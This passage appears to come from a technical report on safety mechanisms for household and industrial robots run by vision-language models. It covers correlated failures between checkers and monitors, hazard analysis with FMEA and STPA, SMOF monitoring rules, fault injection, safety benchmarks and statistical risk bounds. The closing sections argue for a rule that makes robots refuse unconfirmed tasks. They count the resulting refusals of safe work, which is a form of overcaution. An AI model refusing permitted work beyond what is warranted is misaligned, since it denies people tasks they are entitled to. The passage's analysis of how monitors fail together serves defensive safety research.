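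These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not beta factors, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong at the same time. That frequency matters more for a decision gate, which can only approve a plan or hold it back. If two checkers are both wrong about a dangerous plan, both have approved it. Kim, Garg and colleagues do show that shared errors affect checking. When one model graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

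*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how often vision-language models are right or wrong on the same questions about images. Across 17 models from eight families, the correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. On the main test, the 17 models were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. If two checkers each missed 1% of dangerous situations and their misses had the same correlations, both would miss 67 of 10,000 situations if they came from the same family and 53 if they came from different families, compared with 1 if their misses were independent. The models tested were wrong far more than 1% of the time, so the figures for a good checker could differ a lot, but choosing a second checker from a different family would probably give only part of the benefit of an independent one.

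Shared errors can also come with high confidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models confidently chose the same wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. A guardrail that looks for uncertainty would have detected little.

The closest measurement to a checker in use comes from tests on computer screens. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked models to click on a described item, such as a menu entry, and raised an alarm if a second click landed too far from the first. GPT-6.1 missed the target in 23 of 260 tasks.

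| Source of the second click | Wrong clicks detected (of 23) | Correct clicks held back (of 237) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 again | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 14 | 23 |

Asking the same model again detected 17% of its errors, while asking a different model detected 61%. Part of this advantage arises because the different model disagrees more often in general. With thresholds set so that each pairing held back the same number of clicks, the different model detected 9 errors and the same model detected 6.

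Evidence about robot policies is more limited. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that unstable grasps and repeated useless motions were common in every policy it tested on a robot arm, while misunderstandings of the task varied more between policies. This suggests that the policies share weaknesses in execution, but it doesn't show how often two policies fail in the same scene.

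### One camera and three similar models

A household robot's planner, plan checker and failure detector might all use vision-language models and receive images from the same camera. If someone asks the robot to put down a plastic bag of shopping, the planner could choose a flat black surface beside the sink that is actually a glass hob, still hot after being switched off two minutes ago. The checker could classify the surface as a worktop and approve the plan. The failure detector could compare the video with the plan, confirm that the bag is where it should be, and raise no warning as the plastic begins to melt.

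Two shared causes are possible. One is that an ordinary camera doesn't measure heat, as with the hot pan. The other involves the small red light that many hobs have, which stays on until the glass has cooled. If the light is visible in the image and all three models overlook it, the shared cause is in the models, and a differently trained one might have noticed the light.

The robot has three components that could have prevented the accident, and each may have done well in its own tests. Those tests can overstate the protection if their examples don't come from the planner's own mistakes, as was the case with SafeGate's test commands. The planner's mistakes are harder to catch for a checker that is similar to the planner, because situations that mislead one are more likely to mislead the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software security. If models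 from one family write, defend and test a program, the model that writes it can introduce a flaw that the defending model overlooks and the testing model never tests for.

Kim and colleagues admit that correlated failures could weaken their guardrail, because models from different sources can share training data, design choices or evaluation methods. They name Qwen, Llama, Gemini and GPT among the language models, and OpenVLA, GR00T and Gemini Robotics among the robot models. They call for ways to measure the dependence between models.

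Their definitions of external and internal modularity do not explicitly require the guardrail's own parts to be independent of each other. The checker and the detector could run on the same model and still meet both definitions, as long as the planner used a different model.

### What independence costs

A temperature sensor would solve the hob problem more reliably than a fourth model. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 dangerous placements get past both the checker and the detector. A sensor with a fixed limit that misses 1 in 100 dangerous placements, for reasons unrelated to the other two mechanisms' failures, would reduce this to an average of 0.5. The auxiliary sensors that Kim and colleagues propose for checking perception would help here if they measure something different. A camera and a laser scanner can both miss a clean glass door, and both stop working if they share a power supply that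 fails.

A fixed limit also causes unnecessary stops. If a rule forbids the robot to bring anything hotter than 50 °C near a person, the robot can't serve tea. Adding exceptions for cups, adults and saucepans with lids would require the robot to recognise them, which would probably mean relying on a vision-language model again. Simple checks are therefore best suited to situations that are dangerous in almost any context, such as a plastic bag on a hot hob.

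Making mechanisms more independent also tends to increase the total number of false alarms, because fewer of them coincide. In the test by Shi and colleagues, the different model held back 23 correct clicks while detecting 14 errors. A needless stop delays a task on a screen by a few seconds, but it can be dangerous when a robot is carrying a hot pan.

Requiring two of three mechanisms to agree before the robot stops can reduce unnecessary stops. Suppose each mechanism has a 1% miss rate with β = 5%, and a 5% rate of independent false alarms.

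| Rule for stopping | Missed dangerous situations, per 10,000 | Needless stops, per 100 safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| Any one mechanism raises a warning | 5 | 14 |
| At least two raise a warning | 8 | 0.7 |

Under these assumptions, voting adds few misses because most of those that remain have a shared cause that defeats either rule. But if two of the mechanisms use the camera and the third is the temperature sensor, the two that can't measure heat will outvote the one that can. Similarly, in Bugaud's main test, the best model was right and the majority was wrong on 2.5% of the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but that is little help to a guardrail that can't identify which one was right. A sensor with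 evidence that no other mechanism has should be able to stop the robot on its own, and voting is better suited to mechanisms that use comparable evidence.

When models disagree, a system can also check further instead of stopping. In a second experiment with 600 screen tasks, Shi and colleagues collected clicks from three models, had a model score them, and added a direct comparison when the clicks disagreed. The method attempted every task and had an error rate of 9.3%, compared with 13.7% for GPT-6.1 alone. It corrected 34 of GPT-6.1's errors but changed 8 of its correct answers to wrong ones. It needed more than nine model calls per task instead of two, which may be acceptable before a robot starts a task but is too slow while its arm is moving towards someone.

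Engineers can choose better among these options if they measure how much the mechanisms' failures depend on each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to do this for software and applies it to 12 models and 224 programming problems. For a guardrail, engineers could collect the dangerous scenes that one mechanism misses and run the other mechanism on them. If each mechanism misses 1% of dangerous scenes, the first would miss about 100 of 10,000 staged scenes. The second would miss about 1 of those 100 if its failures were fully independent of the first's, and about 6 if β = 5%.

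Butler and Finelli identified a limit to this approach in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. When software must almost never fail, joint failures are too rare for any practical experiment to establish independence. Guardrails that miss 1 situation in 100 fail often enough for engineers to test them. But most of the 10,000 scenes would have to be simulated, and a simulator that renders every image without steam, glare or dirt on the lens would leave out some of the conditions most likely to make the mechanisms fail together.

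## Finding gaps and estimating the remaining risk

Engineers can stage a dangerous scene only if someone has thought of it, so they need a systematic way to list what could go wrong. Two established methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from components, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from commands that could be unsafe.

### Starting from components or from commands

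In an FMEA, engineers split the robot into components, write down what each one is for and list the ways it could fail, with likely causes and effects. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for software-intensive systems in which engineers also score each entry from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number of up to 125. For a household robot, one entry might be a depth camera that keeps sending an old image, so that the action gate protects a place the person's hand has already left. With scores of 5, 3 and 4, its risk priority number would be 60.

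The number helps engineers decide what to work on first, but it can mislead. In Sulaman and colleagues' analysis of a car, an attack that impersonates a measuring device has a severity of 5 but scores only 15, because they rated it as very unlikely. FMEA also considers one cause at a time, so it can miss an accident that requires two faults at once.

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any component is broken. Analysts draw a diagram of which part commands which and what feedback comes back. They then go through every command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "stop the arm", the result might look like this:

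| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The arm keeps moving as a hand enters its path |
| It is wrong in the situation | The arm stops while pressing a hand against the table |
| It comes too early or too late | The arm stops after it has hit the hand |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The arm starts again before the person has moved away |

Finally, the analysts look for causes of each entry, such as a delayed message. STPA can find problems like the trapped hand, where the brakes, the sensors and the stop command may all work as designed.

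### Two lists for one car

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. One researcher had already applied STPA and found 22 hazards. Another then applied FMEA without looking at those results and found 21.

The paper counts 13 hazards as common to both lists, 9 as unique to STPA and 8 as unique to FMEA. However, its detailed comparison matches those 13 FMEA entries to only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries. With these merged, the lists contain 30 distinct hazards:

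| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

FMEA missed several cases in which a false signal makes the car brake needlessly. STPA missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the highest priority number in the FMEA (80). Both methods found software errors and broken components. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for lost or delayed messages, and problems in the interaction between components appeared only among the hazards that STPA alone found.

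The study used one analyst per method and covered only one system, so these differences may come from the analysts as much as from the methods. It is still useful because earlier comparisons of STPA with FMEA and similar methods often involved STPA's developers. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, which is consistent with the finding that either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards.

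The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. STPA found 11 of FMEA's 19 distinct hazards, or 58%. If it also found 58% of all hazards, its 22 imply a total of 38:

22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38

That would leave eight hazards on neither list. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the lists are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. The true total is higher than the estimate if obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, and lower if the methods are good at finding different hazards.

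Neither list contains a human error. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this to how little the braking system depends on human input, but a household robot depends on such input constantly. Odinokov and Yavorskiy, reviewing earlier work, report that the form of FMEA used for factory processes does not adequately capture how people and robots interact. They say that fault tree analysis, a third method, which works backwards from an accident to its causes, often overlooks human factors.

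### Failures, mechanisms and operating modes

To find gaps in the protection, engineers can write down which mechanism handles each failure on the list. They need to do this separately for each operating mode, since a mechanism that protects people in one mode may be switched off in another, as on RobCo's robot. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* similarly derives a vehicle's safety rules from the hazards in each operational mode and environment. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. The evidence it lists for a safety case includes coverage of fallback modes as well as normal operation.

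The table below is for an invented household robot.

| Failure | Language-model plan | VLA without a plan | Teaching by hand | Main camera blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves too fast near a person | Action gate | Action gate | Fixed speed limit | none |
| Robot chooses a harmful action | Decision gate | none | Person teaching | Decision gate, with an old scene |
| Arm stalls or drifts | Failure detector | Failure detector | Person teaching | none |
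| Plastic touches a hot hob | Temperature sensor | Temperature sensor | none, sensor stop disabled | Temperature sensor |
| Shelf is overloaded | none | none | none | none |

Eight of the 20 cells have no mechanism. Four of these are in the bottom row, because nobody is responsible for adding up the weight on a shelf. The failures in the last column share a cause, the loss of one camera, which disables two mechanisms and leaves a third working from an outdated scene. The designer could close the gaps in that column by making the robot stop work when its camera is blocked, provided it can put down whatever it is holding.

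A filled cell means only that a mechanism exists. Engineers also need to record how well it performed in that mode, because a mechanism with a good average can still perform poorly in one mode. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* reports that, on one simulated task, the AEGIS filter avoided collisions in 32% of runs with the obstacle in one arrangement and in 100% with it in another.

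### What remains after the listed failures

Suppose a fleet of these robots encounters 1,000 dangerous events. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Kind of event | Events | Handled in time | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 600 | 99% | 6 |
| Bad plans | 250 | 90% | 25 |
| Policy failures | 100 | 93% | 7 |
| Unlisted | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 91.2% | 88 |

Of the 88 remaining events, 50 are of kinds nobody listed. Improving collision coverage from 99% to 99.9% would reduce the total only to about 83. Identifying half of the unlisted events and handling 90% of those would reduce it to about 66.

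But the manufacturer cannot see the fourth row, so it would count 950 dangerous events, 912 of them handled, and could honestly report 96% coverage. It might also have good reason to work on collisions first if they cause the worst injuries, because the table counts a bruise and a death equally.

### Turning hazards into monitoring rules

Once a hazard is listed, someone still has to decide exactly when a mechanism should intervene. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework, based on safety margins, for generating intervention rules from a risk analysis. A monitor that runs independently of the robot's main software applies these rules. According to LAAS-CNRS, the laboratory where the framework was developed, a rule can refer only to variables that the monitor can observe and interventions that it can trigger.

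A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose a mobile robot may tip over if it drives faster than 0.5 m/s with its arm extended. If it can accelerate at 1 m/s² and its brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, it can gain another 0.1 m/s after the monitor reacts. The monitor must therefore intervene at 0.4 m/s, and the range from 0.4 to 0.5 m/s is the safety margin. With three speed ranges and two arm positions, there are six states:

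| | Below 0.4 m/s | 0.4 to 0.5 m/s | Above 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | No intervention | Lock the arm | Lock the arm |
| Arm extended | No intervention | Brake | Robot may tip over |

SMOF uses the NuSMV model checker. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model checker either confirms that every execution satisfies the requirement or returns a counterexample, which is an execution that violates it. If the designer forgot to lock the arm, the counterexample could be a robot that accelerates to 0.6 m/s with its arm folded and then extends it.

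Braking all the time would also prevent tipping, but the robot would never do any work. SMOF therefore requires permissiveness, which means the monitor must leave the robot able to do its job. Suppose the monitor in the example can brake but cannot lock the arm. To rule out tipping, it would have to keep the robot below 0.5 m/s even with the arm folded, so no set of rules would be both safe and fully permissive. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, the search for rules often fails because the general permissiveness requirement is too demanding. Later extensions help designers diagnose rules that are safe but too restrictive, and suggest additional interventions, such as locking the arm.

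Safety rules that work on their own can still conflict. One rule might keep the gripper locked while it holds a heavy load off the ground, and another might open it when a sensor detects a trapped hand. If a hand is caught under the handle as the robot lifts a crate, the gripper would have to open and stay closed at the same time. A model checker can find this conflict by searching a combined model of both rules for a reachable state in which they require opposite actions. The designer could then have the robot lower the crate before it opens the gripper.

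LAAS-CNRS has applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot from Kuka, an airport maintenance robot from Sterela and a livestock-feeding robot from Kuhn. LAAS-CNRS's *Publications* lists a 2017 study of a robot that measures airport lights. These applications are better evidence of practical use than a laboratory example, but they don't show how many accidents the rules would prevent. Each of these robots also has a narrow job. The designer of a home robot would struggle to express "unsuitable for a toddler" in variables that a monitor can observe.

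The check is also only as accurate as its model. If worn brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot in the example can reach 0.6 m/s with its arm extended, even though the model checker found that it never exceeds 0.5 m/s.

### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers can test such assumptions by fault injection, deliberately causing a fault and recording how the whole system responds. For example, they might freeze the camera image for half a second while a dummy hand approaches the arm, then record whether any mechanism detected the fault, how long the robot took to reach its safe state, and whether that state was safe in the circumstances. Feng and colleagues propose measuring recoverability, a robot's capacity to detect, isolate and compensate for faults, by how often its fallback routines succeed after injected faults and how long they take.

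Agarwal and Raghunathan did this on a small scale when they moved an obstacle's estimated position by 5 cm and measured how much protection their collision filter lost. Odinokov and Yavorskiy also propose injecting faults, such as a covered sensor or a failed cooling system, into their simulated training scenes, but they report no experiments.

The number of tests grows quickly when faults can coincide. With 20 faults, 50 scenes and three operating modes, engineers need 3,000 runs to try each fault once in every scene and mode. The same 20 faults form 190 pairs, and trying each pair in the same way would take 28,500 runs. Simulation makes this many runs possible, and engineers could repeat those with the worst results on a physical robot.

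### Benchmarks for movement and judgement

Benchmarks test robot models on fixed sets of tasks, and some now cover both physical and semantic safety. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 simulated tasks, divided equally into five groups with three levels of difficulty each. Four groups test a VLA's movements, and the fifth tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions.

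The researchers trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, all from the two easier levels of the movement tasks. Any safety violation ended a run and counted as a failure. The table shows the success rates of two of the better models at the easiest and hardest levels.

| Task group | π0.5, easiest | π0.5, hardest | GR00T N1.6, easiest | GR00T N1.6, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
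| Grasping an object by a safe part | 78.7 | 35.3 | 64.7 | 19.3 |
| Working with a simulated person | 84.7 | 83.3 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Avoiding obstacles on a table | 58.0 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55.3 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 |

Grasping suffered most, and its hardest level turned objects into orientations absent from the training data. Most failures did not involve collisions. In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 had a collision in 10.0% of runs and succeeded in 51.3%, so more than a third of runs failed without a collision. Cui, Zhang and colleagues observed arms that stopped too cautiously, swung back and forth until time ran out or reached for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87.0% of runs without any collision, so the tasks were largely feasible.

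For the refusal tasks, the researchers gave two other models a still image and a dangerous instruction. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. Each percentage comes from only five tasks with ten trials each. The refusal rate covers only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

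LIBERO-Safety covers several layers but does not test them together. The models that judged the instructions never controlled the arm, and the VLAs had no decision gate or action gate. If a model accepts an instruction to put a towel on a hot stove, the benchmark does not measure whether the VLA would carry it out or whether another mechanism would stop it. LIBERO-Safety also acknowledges that simulation cannot fully reproduce real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

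*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures task success and safety separately over 800 simulated runs per model. GR00T-N1.7 completed its task in 94.2% of runs but stayed safe in only 72.0%, so at least 22% of its runs were successful but unsafe. OpenVLA, an older model, completed its task in only 69.4% of runs but stayed safe in 77.4%. A manufacturer that compared only success rates would choose the less safe model. Li and colleagues warn that safety benchmarks lag behind what VLAs can do.

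### Known and unknown scenarios

Every test described so far requires someone to choose the fault or scene. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, also deals with scenarios nobody has thought of. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, meaning that the specification leaves something out or the system doesn't perform well enough (ISO, 2022). A car with such an insufficiency can be dangerous even though no part is defective, like the warehouse robot that hits a worker.

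The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. In the examples below, a household robot puts a pot of tea on a table.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the table is bare and the pot is far from the edge | Area 2: the pot is close to the edge |
| Unknown | Area 4: the tablecloth has an unfamiliar pattern | Area 3: a toddler can pull the tablecloth |

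Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from a maker of simulation software, explains that developers' main goal is to discover unknown hazardous scenarios. Once someone thinks of the tablecloth scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. It moves to area 1 if the robot learns to keep hot drinks off tablecloths that a child can reach.

Developers can never show that area 3 is empty. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the standard's more modest aim of showing that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. Makers of household robots could adopt the same scheme, although the standard covers only road vehicles. They would then need a way to estimate how often a robot will meet an unlisted scenario.

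### The chance that the next failure is new

One estimate comes from the failures already on record. Suppose engineers have collected 200 failures and sorted them into types, and that six types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next failure will be of a new type:

P(new type) ≈ number of types seen once ÷ number of failures = 6 ÷ 200 = 3%

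Removing each of the 200 failures from the record in turn shows why this works. In exactly six cases, the removed failure's type does not appear among the other 199, so an engineer who had seen only those 199 would have counted the removed failure as new.

The 3% is a share of failures, not of tasks. If the robot fails in one of every 50 tasks, a new type of failure will occur about once in 1,700 tasks. A household that gives it 100 tasks a day would see one roughly every 17 days. Most of these failures may be harmless, and the estimate does not show which ones could injure someone.

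The estimate also rests on only six types. If chance had produced four or eight instead, it would have been 2% or 4%. The estimate depends on how engineers sort the failures, too. If they combine "dropped a cup" and "dropped a plate" into "dropped an object", two types that each occurred once become one type that occurred twice, and the estimate falls from 3% to 2% although the robot is no safer. Engineers should therefore fix the categories before they count. They also have to notice each failure, and some harm, such as a weakened shelf, may become visible only months later.

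### What a run without failures shows

If engineers have seen no failure at all, they can still calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives such a record a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no failure occurs in n trials, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that bound is about 3 in 1,000. The limit of about 3% on SafeGate's miss rate comes from the same rule with n = 100. If one failure occurs in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

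Performance level d, usually the default for an industrial protective stop, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three million hours without such a failure. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years and a fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days. The fleet's software would have to stay the same throughout.

### Changed tasks and changed models

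The 3/n bound and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that past and future trials come from the same mix of tasks and surroundings, that the trials are independent, and that the robot does not change. A thousand runs of the same simulated scene with almost identical starting positions are not a thousand independent trials.

Suppose a robot has completed 3,000 household tasks without injuring anyone, and a toddler was nearby in only three of them. The bound for the whole mix is 0.1%. For tasks near toddlers, it rests on three trials and is 63%:

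1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63

If a nursery then buys the robot, the figure of 0.1% no longer applies. Even a modest change can raise the risk. π0.5's collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3% when Cui, Zhang and colleagues rearranged the objects in their table tasks. Abeywickrama and colleagues also say that using robots beyond their original safety limits is a source of difficulty.

Updating the model causes a similar problem, because the old trials measured a different system. If the manufacturer of the 1,000 robots updates the VLA every 30 days, each version gets 720,000 hours of use. Even if no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the manufacturer can only show that the failure rate is below about 4 per million hours, which is in the range of performance level b.

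Some results for separate parts, such as an action gate's braking time, may still hold after the update, but the gate will probably have to brake more or less often, and the situations in which it fails may change too. People also tend to find new uses for new robots, since a household that finds its robot more capable is likely to give it harder tasks.

### Refusing unconfirmed tasks

If some failures are missing from every list, the robot needs a response that doesn't depend on recognising them. One option is for the robot to start a task only if its mechanisms confirm that the conditions for it hold. For example, the camera must have a clear view, the software must have identified every object involved and the action gate must have a permitted path. If any confirmation is missing, the robot refuses or asks for help. SafeGate does something similar when it holds back a command because a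 hazard has no template.

This could have prevented the accident with the toddler and the tablecloth if the software had no record of hot drinks on tablecloths. It would not help if the robot mistook bleach for water, because every mechanism would approve the task with high confidence.

The rule also makes robots refuse some safe tasks. In the worked example, suppose the 1,000 dangerous events occurred during a million tasks, and the rule would have stopped 20 of the 50 unlisted events. The remaining total would fall from 88 to 68, a much larger reduction than 99.9% collision coverage would bring. If the rule also refused 5% of safe tasks, the robots would refuse about 50,000 of them, or 2,500 for each accident prevented.

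The designer could limit the rule to tasks that involve heat, blades, chemicals or heavy loads. If these make up a tenth of safe tasks and include 15 of the 20 preventable accidents, the number of safe tasks refused per accident prevented falls to about 330. All these rates are invented, and the real ones could be much worse if the robot refused tasks in every unfamiliar scene, as the novelty detectors in Sentinel's box test would have made it do.

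Slowing down is a cheaper response for some hazards. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed:

E = ½mv²

An arm with 4 kg of moving mass has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and 0.125 joules at 0.25 m/s. If the robot slows to a quarter of its speed whenever a confirmation is missing, a collision has one sixteenth of the energy, whatever caused it. However, the movement takes four times as long, and slowing down doesn't prevent harms unrelated to impact, such as pouring bleach into a glass.

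Refusal is also safer before a task than during one. A robot that declines to lift a hot pan leaves it on the stove, where the household expects it to be. If the robot's camera fails while it is carrying the pan to the counter, it can't safely just stop, because it would still be holding the pan. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting the robot lift the pan only if it already knows a clear place to put it down, and by using fault injection to test whether it can get there without its camera.
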